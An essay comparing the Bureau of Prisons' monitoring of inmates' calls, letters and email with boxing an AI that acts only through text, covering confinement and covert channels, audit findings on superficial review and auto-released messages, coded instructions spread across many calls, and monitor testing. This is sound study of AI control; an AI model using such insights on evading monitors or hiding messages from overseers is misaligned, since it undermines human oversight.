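# What prisons' attempts to control inmates' communication suggest about containing an AI that acts only through text

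## Boxing an AI and monitoring a prisoner

Boxing an AI system means letting it affect the world only through a narrow, controlled channel such as text. The hope is that people could get useful work from a system they do not fully trust if it can only write and someone checks the writing. Prisons have worked on a similar problem for much longer. Inmates may write letters, make calls and send emails, and staff try to stop them from using these to direct crime outside.

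Prison staff do not always succeed in controlling inmates' communication. In the early 1980s, inmates at the US Penitentiary at Marion, Illinois, then the most secure prison in the federal system, used prison telephones to help arrange two serious escape attempts, according to *Federal Inmate Access to Telephones*, a 1999 review by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The inmates could only talk over these telephones. It is less clear how much of this applies to software, and answering that requires defining some terms.

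Output monitoring means checking a system's output for harmful content or hidden purposes, before or after the output is released. A prison officer does this when reading outgoing post. A gatekeeper is a person who reads a confined system's output and can also widen its access, for example by connecting it to the internet. A covert channel is a way of passing information that a system's designers did not intend or do not watch, such as two inmates tapping on a shared water pipe. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on an online forum about AI risk and reasoning, divides boxing into two problems: preventing the system from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing its gatekeeper to let it out. People have explored the second problem through a role-playing game over text chat.

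### From confined programs to confined AI

The technical problem is older than concerns about containing AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. The program could leak the data openly, by writing it to a file the owner can read, or less obviously, by encoding it in the amount charged if the owner receives a copy of the bill. It could also alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, so that a second program running at the same time can detect the pattern from changes in the computer's speed. This channel is slow and noisy, but with a suitable encoding it can transmit information reliably as long as the first program has some effect on the second's performance.

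Lampson used "covert channel" only for routes like this last one, which nobody intended to carry information at all. He called the bill a "legitimate" channel. Later writers used "covert channel" more broadly.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical and proposed weaker rules. If a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too. The customer must also determine everything that the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, a rule Lampson called masking. Enforcing masking on covert channels may mean slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity, which can waste a lot of computing resources. A less wasteful option is to tolerate some leakage and limit the channel's bandwidth, or how much information it can carry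 in a given time. For example, restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to somewhere between a few bits and a few tens of bits.

An AI that answers questions is harder to confine than Lampson's program. Its answer is a legitimate channel, like the program's bill, but a page of prose can carry far more than the few tens of bits that fit in a bill. Masking doesn't help either, because an operator who could dictate the answer in advance would have no reason to ask.

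The philosopher David Chalmers reached a related conclusion in 2010 about machines much more intelligent than people. He imagined developing them inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape, and called the ideal a "leakproof singularity", the singularity being a rapid process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. He argued that a perfectly leakproof version is impossible or at least pointless, because people have to observe the system to get anything from it, and observing it already lets information out. He also worried that a system with access to human writing could model human psychology and work out what would get it released, so he wanted to limit the information going in as well as out. He still thought virtual confinement was worth using for early, weaker systems, and almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. Because his pessimism was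 about superintelligence, a reader can accept most of his argument while doubting that boxing must fail against any capable system.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed and criticised various methods of controlling an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. This is the kind of boxed AI most like a prisoner writing letters, and they judged that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

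### Why text is enough

Text has an effect only when a person or machine acts on it. A person may follow a piece of advice, approve a payment or repeat a claim. A computer will run text that happens to be a program. Another AI system may treat text as instructions and carry them out with tools that the boxed system never had. In the last two cases, the text may take effect before any human reads it. An AI restricted to text can therefore still bring about things that it cannot do directly.

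Inmates have used prison telephones to commit crimes. In 1976 investigators traced $100,000 in fraudulent calls to inmates of a federal detention centre in New York. Other inmates made threatening calls to judges. By 1983 an internal task force of the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which runs the federal system, had described abuses ranging from nuisance calls to "the arranging of murder contracts".

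### How inmates communicate, and who checks

Until the early 1970s, federal inmates could make one collect call every three months, on a staff telephone, after staff had approved a written request. In the mid-1970s the Bureau began installing pay telephones, which relieved staff of placing the calls. By 1976, inmates in 31 of its 38 institutions could dial for themselves, with no limit on the number of calls. After the Marion escape attempts and similar trouble, the 1983 task force proposed going back to one ten-minute call every two weeks. The Bureau's senior staff refused. They reasoned that the problem was "the few cases of serious abuse", not the amount of calling, and chose to record every call except those to attorneys. Under the computerised system the Bureau developed in 1988, the only limit on the number of calls was an inmate's ability to pay.

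None of this was inevitable. In 1995, when most states surveyed gave inmates almost unlimited access, Texas allowed one five-minute call every 90 days.

The Bureau later added email for inmates not under special restrictions. It was available in 11 facilities in 2006 and in all the Bureau's facilities by 2009. The table shows the ordinary arrangements. It draws on the Code of Federal Regulations' *Contact with Persons in the Community*, as it stood in August 2026, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Inmate Communications* (2020).

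| Channel | What staff do | Where they hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming letters | Open and inspect all of them; read them as often as security seems to require | They open properly marked mail from lawyers and courts in front of the inmate, check it for contraband and do not read it |
| Outgoing letters | May read mail from pretrial inmates and from medium- and high-security prisons, where inmates may not seal it | Sentenced inmates in minimum- and low-security prisons may usually seal theirs; mail to lawyers, courts, Congress and the press normally goes out sealed from any prison |
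| Telephone calls | Listen to at least 5 percent of calls by the general population | They may not monitor a properly placed call to an attorney |
| Email | Read a random selection, with no fixed share | For general-population inmates, they need a reason before sending a foreign-language message for translation |
| Visits | Supervise the room | Most prisons lack the equipment to follow conversations adequately |

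Stricter rules apply to high-risk inmates, including everyone with a known link to terrorism. Bureau policy requires staff to monitor all of these inmates' social communications, which means everything except privileged exchanges with lawyers and courts. Inmates also talk to one another in the cellblock, where most conversation goes unrecorded unless the prison has installed special equipment.

Much of this traffic in state prisons now runs through tablets. *The Digital Prison Panopticon* (Makar, 2025) cites a count of 48 prison systems that offered them in 2024, compared with 12 states in 2019. Two companies, ViaPath and Securus, dominate the market, and their products can screen mail and listen to calls, which officers used to do. Part of the checking has therefore moved from prisons to contractors that also earn money from the messages.

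Prisons put up with the risk for several reasons, and the first that officials give is family. Federal rules describe telephone privileges as a way of keeping up community and family ties, and the Bureau holds that such ties ease an inmate's return to society and reduce reoffending. The Bureau had little evidence that they reduce reoffending when the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General asked for it in the late 1990s. It cited three studies, none of which had examined telephones, though one found that prisoners with fewer ties to society were more likely to commit further crimes after release. It later supplied eight more, and the few that dealt with telephones suggested only that inmates could use them to stay in contact with relatives. It is easier to establish what contact means to the people involved. Makar quotes Phillip Vance Smith II, who is serving life without parole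 and texts his girlfriend three or four times a day, after years of relying on weekly letters.

Law is another reason. Prisoners need to speak candidly to lawyers and complain to courts or members of Congress, so the rules protect a privileged channel that monitors may not read. Ordinary contact has weaker protection. According to Makar, courts generally uphold a restriction if the prison has a rational security interest in it. Inmates can still sue, and in 1993 a free-speech class action led a federal judge to halt the new telephone system when the Bureau had installed it in 41 of 84 facilities. The settlement two years later preserved collect calling and allowed each inmate a list of up to 30 approved numbers.

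Prison officials also had practical reasons to avoid restricting calls. Wardens who reviewed the telephones in 1984 warned that cutting calls could damage morale and cause unrest. In 1987 the Bureau's Correctional Services Branch opposed a list of approved numbers, arguing that open calling helped investigators. Computer-assisted monitoring had by then produced several hundred cases. The Branch argued that a list would push the same conversations into the visiting room, where no machine recorded them, or lead inmates to reach forbidden numbers through three-way calls. An AI developer could make a similar case for leaving a monitored channel open, but the argument holds only if someone is actually monitoring it.

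### Matching the parts

In this comparison, the inmate corresponds to the AI system. The officers who read letters and listen to calls correspond to the operator (the company or person running the system) and any software that helps check its output. A warden who can approve another telephone number or lift a restriction has roughly the gatekeeper's role. The outside associate who acts on the inmate's messages corresponds to the reader of the AI's text, which may be a person, a program or another AI system. Both settings also have insiders, people with authorised access who help the confined party because of a bribe, a threat, persuasion or attachment.

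Some of Lampson's rules have close counterparts in prison regulations. He lets a confined program call only programs that are trusted or confined themselves. Similarly, inmates need special approval to write to each other, and staff at both prisons may always read the letters. The ban on transferring a call to a third party also helps stop inmates from reaching someone through an intermediary.

The prison analogy is probably weakest for the inmate's outside associate. An inmate usually writes to someone who already knows him and wants to help, and the two may have agreed on a code before the arrest. Most people who read an AI's answers have no prior relationship with it and have purposes of their own, so the AI lacks a willing accomplice. But people who asked for advice are inclined to follow it, and they have less reason to be suspicious than an officer reading a gang leader's mail. A second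 copy of the same model might be closer to the old associate, since the two would have the same training even without any earlier contact. Copying also helps the operator, who can run a model again on the same question, which a warden can't do with an inmate.

The privileged channel also lacks an obvious AI counterpart. The closest might be output that an operator has promised its customers not to inspect, but that promise would protect the customer's privacy, whereas legal mail is kept private to protect the inmate.

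### The schemes nobody caught

Most knowledge of crime directed from prison comes from discovered schemes, which are unlikely to be typical. A reader can't tell from a list of ten discovered plots whether there were twelve in total (a detection rate of 83 percent) or five hundred (a rate of 2 percent).

In 1984 the warden of the federal prison at Ashland, Kentucky, had staff review recorded calls for 19 days. They found 15 incidents in which inmates openly discussed illegal or forbidden activities, even though they knew the prison might be listening. Staff had been monitoring less than 2 percent of the recordings. The warden called the review cursory, so the total can't be estimated from those 15 incidents, and the review could only catch inmates who spoke plainly. Federal rules let a warden reject a letter that contains a code, but this helps only if the reader recognises the code.

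A later audit by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found the same kind of gap. It identified more than 7,000 emails from 2015 to 2017 that staff had not monitored at all, and further testing showed that some needed the attention of counterterrorism experts. The Washington Times (2020) reported two letters from the same audit that the Bureau had missed, one in which a high-risk inmate's wife said she intended to compromise a member of the prison's staff, and another in which an inmate threatened a television talk show host.

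Lampson had noticed the same asymmetry in software. A customer can see the wrong results when a program does its job badly, but a data leak generally leaves no sign. Case files also omit plans that inmates abandoned for fear of the monitors, so they can understate a control's successes as well as its failures. A low count of known plots is therefore weak evidence that a control works. Better evidence comes from auditors who reread a sample of what the monitors passed, and from crimes discovered outside that investigators traced back to a cell.

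## Federal prisons and the cost of reading everything

In 1999, 2006 and 2020, the Inspector General of the Department of Justice (DOJ) published reviews of how the Federal Bureau of Prisons monitors its inmates. Over those two decades the Bureau tried to check more of what inmates said and wrote, and the reviews show how far its staff fell behind.

The three reviews by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General rest on different kinds of evidence. *Criminal Calls* (1999) drew on visits to nine prisons, interviews with more than 70 Bureau employees, and questionnaires sent to 66 prisons, all 94 US Attorneys' Offices (the federal prosecutors), the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. None of the law enforcement agencies indexed its cases by whether an inmate had used a prison telephone, so the people who replied relied mostly on memory. For the 2006 review, inspectors visited ten prisons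 after it emerged that three terrorists held at Florence, Colorado, had written about 90 letters to extremists abroad. For the 2020 audit, auditors could use logs from the Bureau's email and telephone systems, and they also interviewed over 100 officials and visited seven locations. The 1999 review is therefore most useful on crimes that ended in court, and the 2020 audit on how monitors spent their time.

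### What 3.5 percent of the calls caught

In the late 1990s federal inmates made roughly 200,000 calls a day, and the Bureau's staff listened to about 3.5 percent of them. Staff could have listened to recordings of the rest later but rarely did. At the nine prisons the inspectors visited, no telephone monitor worked in the evening, when inmates called most.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Review of Inmate Telephone Abuse* drew on a questionnaire answered by 72 US Attorneys' Offices, which together recalled 117 recent prosecutions of inmates who had used prison telephones to commit crimes. The review's summary counts 11 prosecutions for murder or attempted murder, although a later chapter counts nine. The inspectors could establish how the crime came to light in 104 cases. Prison staff had discovered 28 of these, of which 22 were attempts to bring drugs into a prison. The prisons'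 investigators saw their job as keeping the institution secure, and they mostly found crimes that threatened its security.

The DEA's offices reported 12 cases in federal prisons, and the Bureau had detected none of them. This is weaker evidence against the Bureau than it seems, because the Bureau normally referred crimes to the FBI, so the DEA would mainly have known about cases that began elsewhere. But two FBI agents who had worked on crimes at the Lewisburg and Allenwood prisons in Pennsylvania, and who would have received such referrals, could not name a significant case that telephone monitoring had uncovered. Their cases had started with other intelligence, usually from an informant.

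The Bureau disputed that abuse was widespread, arguing that a hundred or so prosecutions were few for a system of its size. It held about 113,000 inmates in April 1999, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. Fine (2000) replied in *Use of Prison Telephones by Federal Inmates to Commit Crime*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee for the Inspector General's office, that the number of prosecutions was low largely because the Bureau monitored so few calls. That was a reasonable reply, but a count based on 3.5 percent of calls can't show that abuse is common either.

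The review describes one attempt to estimate the base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful. A private company compared 1,595 of the numbers that inmates dialled most often from Lorton, a prison outside the Bureau of Prisons' system, with an FBI database, and about 31 percent matched. However, the base rate remained unknown, because the database included any number that a target of an FBI investigation had called, so a match might have been someone uninvolved, such as a suspect's dentist, and the numbers that inmates dial most may not resemble the rest.

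### The labour of listening

The auditors found in 2020 that calls by high-risk inmates lasted nine minutes on average. If all 200,000 daily calls were that long, listening to them would have taken roughly 30,000 hours a day, or 3,750 eight-hour shifts. That is one shift for every 30 inmates. With each listener working five days a week, the Bureau would have needed about 5,250 of them, before allowing for holidays or illness.

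The true figure could be lower. The nine-minute average leaves out calls of a minute or less, and the Bureau preferred an estimate of 1.1 connected calls per inmate per day, which would cut the total to about 124,000 calls and 2,300 shifts. The figure could also be higher, because monitors take longer over a call than the call lasts. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Recent BOP Corrective Efforts* describes a 1996 survey at the Allenwood complex that assumed a monitor could get through 28 to 30 calls in a shift, or one every 16 or 17 minutes. Forty monitors at that pace would have covered about 15 percent of the complex's 7,500 daily calls. Monitoring all 200,000 calls at the same pace would take about 7,000 shifts a day.

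In the late 1990s, a Justice Department working group decided that listening to every inmate call would not be cost-effective. Its members from the FBI and DEA said their agencies, even with unlimited access to the recordings, could not spare the people to hear them all and decipher inmates' codes. The group also relied on the Bureau of Prisons' assertion that few calls involved crime, though the Bureau had no study to support it.

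The inspectors wanted to reduce the number of calls instead. In *Analysis*, another chapter of the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's 1999 review, they argued that even many more monitors would not be enough and recommended capping each inmate's monthly minutes. A group of wardens had already proposed a cap of 300 minutes. This would not have affected most inmates, since nearly three-quarters of those at the nine prisons used less than that.

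The 300-minute limit was in force by the time of the 2020 audit. In April 2017, staff at the seven locations the auditors visited monitored 20.8 percent of calls by the general population. The locations were not a representative sample, but that is still a large increase from 3.5 percent, and the limit probably helped.

Meanwhile the Bureau had given inmates email. Between January 2015 and mid-September 2017, they sent more than 390 million messages and received more than 420 million, a combined total of over 800,000 a day. The Bureau had expected email to reduce postal mail, but when it introduced the service at 17 institutions, postal mail declined only slightly. A single email can run to 13,000 characters. Even at half a minute per email, reading them all would take about 850 eight-hour shifts a day, on top of the calls and letters.

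### Calls that staff heard and calls they missed

The case of Rayful Edmond shows that more listening would not have solved the whole problem. Edmond, who prosecutors said had controlled as much as 30 percent of the cocaine market in Washington, D.C., arrived at the Lewisburg penitentiary in September 1990 with a life sentence. Less than a month later, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Case Studies of Inmate Telephone Abuse*, a monitor listened to one of his calls and reported what seemed to be drug deals. Monitors filed two more reports by the following January.

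Almost nothing followed. A lieutenant in the prison's investigative office said he had consulted an FBI agent, who told him to watch Edmond closely. The inspectors found no sign that the prison passed on anything further. The FBI opened its own investigation in August 1991 because an informant had contacted it. In November 1992 federal prosecutors wrote to the warden that Edmond was spending two or more hours a day arranging drug deals by telephone, but he kept his privileges. He kept arranging deals until 1994, when another informant led the FBI to the evidence that made him cooperate.

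The FBI agent explained that Lewisburg's inmates made more than 80,000 calls a month, and that the FBI would not generally open an investigation over a single suspicious one. The number of calls kept monitors from hearing most of them, and it also made a report about any one call less useful. An AI company that uses software to flag suspicious outputs will have the same problem if it has too few people to investigate the flags.

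Edmond told the inspectors in 1998 that the details of a deal might take up ten seconds of a two-hour conversation. If he told an associate that his new girlfriend was six feet tall and lived on 22nd Street, he meant that he had six kilos of cocaine to sell for $22,000. He said guards from rural areas didn't have the "street knowledge" to follow this. Arranging a delivery into the prison typically took 10 to 15 calls over two days, with a piece of the plan in each, so a monitor who heard only one of them might have found nothing wrong with it.

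Edmond also said that a limit of two calls a week would have made his business difficult or impossible. He was a convicted dealer who had been cooperating with the government, which is reason for some caution, but the claim is plausible for a trade that depends on negotiation. It supports limiting a channel's bandwidth, though such a limit does much less against a crime that needs only one instruction.

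Anthony Jones needed very few calls to order a murder from prison. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Anthony Jones*, he was a Baltimore drug dealer serving 37 months for a firearms offence in Allenwood's low-security prison when he learned that a grand jury was investigating him. On 21 February 1997 he used a prison telephone to order the murder of his step-brother, whom he suspected of testifying. He first used private slang, then gave a similar order in plain words in a later call. The prison recorded both conversations. His step-brother was dead by 26 February. Another man Jones had ordered his associates to kill survived several gunshot wounds.

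Anyone who heard the plain version would have understood it. Investigators went through the recordings in March. The prison also had reason to watch Jones from the start, since his file contained a memorandum in which a prosecutor called him "very violent" and said he would face a homicide indictment. In January, staff had caught him making a forbidden three-way call and given him 15 hours of extra duty.

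After a jury convicted Jones of murder in May 1998, the Bureau placed him in Allenwood's medium-security prison with full telephone privileges. The staff responsible for him there said they did not know about the conviction. The Bureau restricted his calls only after the inspectors asked about them.

Language was another obstacle. None of the nine prisons had monitors fluent in French, Russian, Chinese or Arabic, and many federal prisons had no monitor fluent in Spanish. In 1997 investigators at Allenwood became suspicious of letters written in Spanish by Freddy Aguilera, a member of the Cali drug cartel. They copied the letters and let them go out. When the FBI translated the copies, it found threats to witnesses and prosecutors and a map showing where everyone sat in the courtroom. Checking a message after delivery can help a prosecutor, but it is too late to stop the recipient from acting.

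Leavenworth, in Kansas, monitored inmates' calls better than the other eight prisons on the inspectors' list. Elsewhere, monitoring was usually a rotating post of about 18 months, with no formal training in codes or detecting three-way calls. Several monitors said they had only just learned the job when they had to leave it. Leavenworth had a permanent monitor who knew the inmates and how they used the telephones. She set the system to alert her when particular inmates placed a call, ran reports on people who called excessively, and compared telephone reports with the visiting-room database. Monitors at three of the nine prisons did not know the alert function existed.

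The inspectors judged her programme "far superior", but they did not report how many crimes it uncovered. One employee at one prison is also weak evidence. Still, her method suits the problem Edmond described. Someone who follows the same person over time and can combine several sources will more easily notice a plan spread over a dozen calls. The equivalent for an AI system would be a monitor that examines its outputs both individually and together across many conversations.

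### What "monitored" meant in the logs

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2006) concluded that the Bureau had not effectively monitored terrorist inmates' letters or spoken communications. Many of the staff who read the mail also had to monitor phone calls. By then the Bureau had begun to respond to the Florence letters, and the inspectors noted that it had hired full-time Arabic translators. The Bureau's director then introduced the full-monitoring rule for high-risk inmates. It was much stricter than any requirement in 1999, and on paper the prisons nearly met it.

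Between August 2017 and February 2018, high-risk inmates across the federal system sent and received 1.7 million emails, 99 percent of which were logged as reviewed by staff. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General doubted that this showed careful reading. Its auditors watched one employee read inmates' emails while listening to inmates' calls. Another listened to calls with a loud television on while operating a security checkpoint that staff were passing through. Employees said that multitasking was the only way to finish. The system did not record how long anyone spent on an email, so the auditors could not tell whether an employee had read it carefully or only clicked on it.

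The email system also released each message automatically after an hour, even if no one had read it, unless an employee had put it on hold. This contradicted the Bureau's policy for high-risk inmates, which required staff to review each email before delivery. When staff were too busy to read messages within the hour, the system delivered them unread, without anyone having decided to relax the control.

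The telephone logs allowed a better test, because they showed when an employee selected each recording. If someone opened a ten-minute call at 1:05 and another call two and a half minutes later, that person could not have heard all of the first. The auditors applied this method to 53,675 calls by terrorist inmates that the system listed as monitored, and found that staff had heard only part of 14,114 of them, or 26 percent. In most of those cases, staff had heard less than a quarter of the call. For other high-risk inmates, the share of partly heard calls was 20 percent.

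Across both groups, the log showed that only 44 of about 331,000 calls had never been opened, while the timings showed that staff had cut short the playback of about 70,000. The number of calls that staff didn't fully listen to is probably higher still, because an employee who left a recording playing while doing something else would have passed the test.

The rate varied between prisons. Staff at the federal detention centre in Brooklyn had cut short 49 percent of terrorist inmates' calls, against 14 percent at the Metropolitan Correctional Center, also in New York City. Differences in staffing or local habit seem a more likely explanation than differences between the inmates, though the auditors did not test this.

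For the general population, staff only had to meet the 5 percent minimum, and one employee admitted choosing one-minute calls to raise the percentage. More than 14 percent of the calls that staff at the seven locations monitored in April 2017 lasted a minute or less. The auditors did not check how much of each longer call staff had heard, so the 20.8 percent figure for that month is an upper limit.

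Postal records were even weaker, because each prison counted its letters by hand. For 2015, the Bureau reported only two unreviewed pieces of high-risk mail out of more than 800,000. Those two did not include the wife's letter from that October about compromising a staff member.

In any system that monitors outputs, a log entry of "reviewed" shows that a message was put in front of a reader, not that the reader understood it. Software can produce the same misleading entry, even though it does not get bored or distracted. A program might examine only the beginning of a long output, or approve an output by default when it runs out of time, much as the prison email system did. It might also process every word and miss what the words mean to the intended reader.

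An operator can measure the gap by planting known harmful outputs and counting how many the monitor catches. This is easier with software than with prison officers, because the operator can repeat the test thousands of times without the monitor detecting it, provided the planted outputs resemble real ones. The operator learns little about kinds of hidden message they have not thought of, but the result is much better evidence than a 99 percent completion rate.

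### Seven thousand unread emails

The auditors also found that the email system could highlight certain words when an employee opened a message, but did not adequately alert staff to messages that nobody had opened. Officials said they had shortened the national word list, which once ran to four pages, because it flagged many emails that didn't need closer scrutiny. Prisons could add their own words, but two of those the auditors visited had added none.

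The auditors began with 32 terms that might indicate a threat and narrowed them to ten by dropping the broader ones. They report searching emails from mid-August 2017 to mid-February 2018 and finding the more than 7,000 unread emails, each of which contained at least one of the ten terms. They read 100 of these emails, ten chosen at random for each term.

Most were ordinary conversation. Eight contained something that the auditors thought needed further review:

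- Four were requests for publications by extremist writers.
- Two were conversations about preparing for war and striking the enemy first.
- One asked a foreign organisation for advice about a leadership struggle in a prison religious group.
- One tried to set up an account with a call-forwarding service, against the Bureau's rules.

A counterterrorism intelligence specialist then examined the eight and referred three to the Bureau's Counterterrorism Unit, which monitored the three inmates. The Bureau later stopped monitoring two of them, and the third left its custody. The auditors did not report that any of the three had been planning an attack.

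If the same shares held for all 7,000 emails, about 560 would have needed review and 210 would have led to a referral. These estimates are imprecise because the sample was only 100 emails. For the eight in 100 that needed review, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 to 15 percent, or roughly 290 to 1,050 emails. For referrals, it is about 1 to 8.5 percent, or roughly 70 to 590 emails.

These ranges are only illustrative, and the auditors said their samples did not allow projection. They took ten emails for each term, however common it was. If one frequent and mostly innocent word accounted for most of the 7,000, the true numbers could be much lower. The search also missed any email that used none of the ten terms, so it would not have caught Edmond's sentence about his girlfriend.

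The test does give a rough idea of how much reading each referral takes. Readers went through about 33 emails per referral, after a search had narrowed the pool from what was probably more than 100 million messages. Without that search, a far smaller share of the emails they read would almost certainly have led to referrals. This is the practical reason to let software choose what people read, which prisons have since tried with telephone calls.

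Another way to reduce the reading is to check every message only for a few dangerous inmates, but this depends on knowing who they are. The auditors found 28 inmates with apparent links to terrorism who were missing from the Bureau's list, and the Bureau agreed that 23 of them belonged on it. Courts and arresting agencies did not always tell the Bureau about such links, so its staff sometimes relied on news reports. Inmates on the list could also try to use the email account of an inmate who was not on it. The Bureau had installed fingerprint readers to prevent this, but some wardens had not authorised them and some readers were not in use.

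### Nineteen recommendations

The audit made 19 recommendations, 17 to the Bureau and two to the office of the Deputy Attorney General. They included ending the automatic delivery of high-risk inmates' email, alerting managers when staff had not listened to a whole call, and making sure monitors gave messages proper attention. The Bureau and the Deputy Attorney General's office agreed to all 19.

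When the audit appeared in March 2020, the Inspector General's office listed every recommendation as "resolved", meaning that the Bureau had accepted it. The office closes a recommendation only when it receives evidence that the agency has acted, and it had not yet closed any. In one recommendation, the office asked the Bureau to set a standard for how much of the general population's email its staff should read. The Bureau instead promised a plan for checking whether a contractor's services met the terms of its contract, and the office still marked the recommendation as resolved.

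Several of the Bureau's own employees had proposed the simpler approach of limiting how many emails an inmate could send and receive, or charging more than the existing five cents a minute. The auditors agreed that effective monitoring needed "reasonable limitations", much as the inspectors had said about telephone calls in 1999, but none of the 19 recommendations was to cap email.

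## Software that listens to inmates' calls

The Federal Bureau of Prisons has since turned to software. In 2025 it asked companies for a system that could transcribe, translate and analyse inmates' calls and messages across its 120 institutions and score them by risk. LEO Technologies, which sells a monitoring system called Verus, won a five-year contract worth more than $106 million, according to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract*. The news came out in May 2026, according to Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026).

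### From a recording to a flag

Older telephone systems recorded calls but did little to help staff find the important ones. Riverside County, California, said in 2024 that its jails' system only let staff play recordings back and search them by telephone number or an inmate's personal identification number. An investigator who wanted every call about a particular street had to listen to all the recordings.

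Verus uses Amazon's speech-recognition service to transcribe recordings from a prison's existing telephone system, then searches the transcripts. In 2019 the search relied heavily on words and phrases that LEO's own investigators had entered. Francescani (2019), in *US prisons and jails using AI to mass-monitor millions of inmate calls*, reported that the company placed these investigators inside the agencies that bought the system. They kept adding local slang, since an AK-47 might be a "stick" in Alabama and a "chopper" elsewhere. When the software flagged a conversation, they decided whether to alert the jail or the police.

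A keyword search can't distinguish between different meanings of a word. Officials in Suffolk County, New York, sometimes searched for "mara", which can mean a gang or just a group of friends. A language model can use the rest of the conversation to choose between the two. LEO now advertises models that it says can identify context, coded language and relationships between people, according to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*. But a model's flag is harder to check. A reviewer can see at once why a keyword search picked out a call, but may have to take a model's explanation on trust.

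### From county jails to the federal system

LEO began marketing Verus in 2017 and was operating in five states by October 2019. By 2026 the company reported more than 250 facilities and 4.2 billion minutes of processed communications. Other agencies want similar systems. WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026) reports that the sheriff's office in New Orleans plans to use AI on calls from its jail. Kimery's *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers in AI surveillance* (2026) reports that the US immigration agency wants to combine voice identification, video analysis and detention records.

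The telephone companies have also built their own tools. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2025 that Securus had trained a model on years of recorded inmate calls and piloted it on calls, texts and emails. Securus and ViaPath have made AI monitoring a default part of their services, according to The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards*. A prison can therefore acquire AI monitoring just by renewing its telephone contract.

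In 2019 LEO quoted $500,000 to $600,000 a year for a facility with about 1,000 inmates, or $500 to $600 per inmate. Cook County, Illinois, considered a pilot but decided it cost too much. The price may have fallen since then. If the Bureau's contract covers all 120 institutions, it costs about $177,000 a year for each, roughly a third of the 2019 price. Ohio's legislature set aside $1 million for software to analyse all inmate calls in the state's prisons.

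### Who pays

Taxpayers pay for some of this. The US Department of Justice gave Suffolk County $700,000 in 2020, which LeoTech announced in *Suffolk County Sheriff's Office Awarded $700K for Innovative Policing Strategies* (2020). The county's congressman has requested more federal money for 2027 to pay for real-time transcription.

Inmates and their families can also pay for monitoring through the price of calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) caps that price at a figure between its low and high estimates of the cost per minute. In 2024 it left five of seven categories of security costs, including call monitoring, out of the low estimate. The FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communication Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025) reversed this and counted all $569.9 million in security costs that companies had reported.

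The new caps took effect for companies on 6 April 2026. Prisons may now charge 11 cents a minute for audio calls, up from 6 cents under the 2024 rules, and jails may charge 10 to 19 cents depending on their size. These figures include up to 2 cents for the facility's costs. A 15-minute call from a prison can cost $1.65 instead of 90 cents. The change will cost families an estimated $215 million a year, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *FCC Raises Phone Rate Caps, Increasing Burden on Poor Families* (2025).

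The FCC argued that the lower caps had led some facilities to drop security tools and others to stop offering calls. Bertram (2025), in *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps*, replied that the agency could name only one sheriff who had ended telephone service, in Baxter County, Arkansas. The sheriff shut off the jail's phones on 30 March 2025. Quandt (2026), in *When Phone Calls Are Shut Off for Prisoners*, reported that one detainee's two younger children had no contact with him for three months, because the jail also bars visitors under seven. One jail is weak evidence for a national rule, though the FCC also relied on statements from telephone companies about other facilities.

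The caps may change again. UCC Media Justice, a campaign group, is challenging the 2025 increase and expects oral argument in 2027. According to the group, a federal appeals court upheld most of the 2024 rules in October 2026. The court left the question of security costs for the challenge to the 2025 increase.

### Success stories and county records

LEO and its customers report many successes. Francescani described a Suffolk County inmate who allegedly threatened on a call to kill his judge and prosecutor, and an Alabama inmate who taught his wife to paint a dissolved drug onto postcards. In Birmingham, Alabama, a man asked relatives to fetch a locked case from his impounded car and told them the code. Police got there first and found cocaine and heroin. The company also said its alerts had prevented dozens of suicide attempts in two years.

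Some of these cases are probably real successes, and the Birmingham one is specific enough to be convincing. But the company and its customers chose which cases to describe, and it is hard to know whether someone would have attempted suicide without an alert. The stories also omit the calls the software missed and the time staff spent on false alarms.

The best outside evidence comes from Suffolk County records that Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski obtained for *AI surveillance takes U.S. prisons by storm*. The records show that the county used Verus on more than 2.5 million calls between April 2019 and May 2020, which led to 96 "actionable intelligence reports", or about one for every 26,000 calls. They also show that the county scanned up to 600,000 minutes of calls a month. If both figures are right, the average call lasted less than three and a half minutes, so the 2.5 million may include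 many calls that ended almost immediately.

It isn't clear whether 96 reports is a good result. A single report that prevented a murder might justify the whole programme, but the total does not separate murders from lesser matters, and the sheriff's office also used Verus to find inmates who were illegally collecting unemployment benefits. The total also doesn't show how many flags staff had to read to produce the reports, or how many harmful calls the software missed. A buyer would need a comparison between jails that use Verus and similar jails that don't, which neither the company's stories nor the county's count provides.

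Robert Hood, a former warden of the federal "Supermax" prison in Florence, Colorado, thought such software could be valuable if it did not replace informants and daily contact with inmates. That seems sensible, because many of the federal telephone cases in the 1990s began with an informant.

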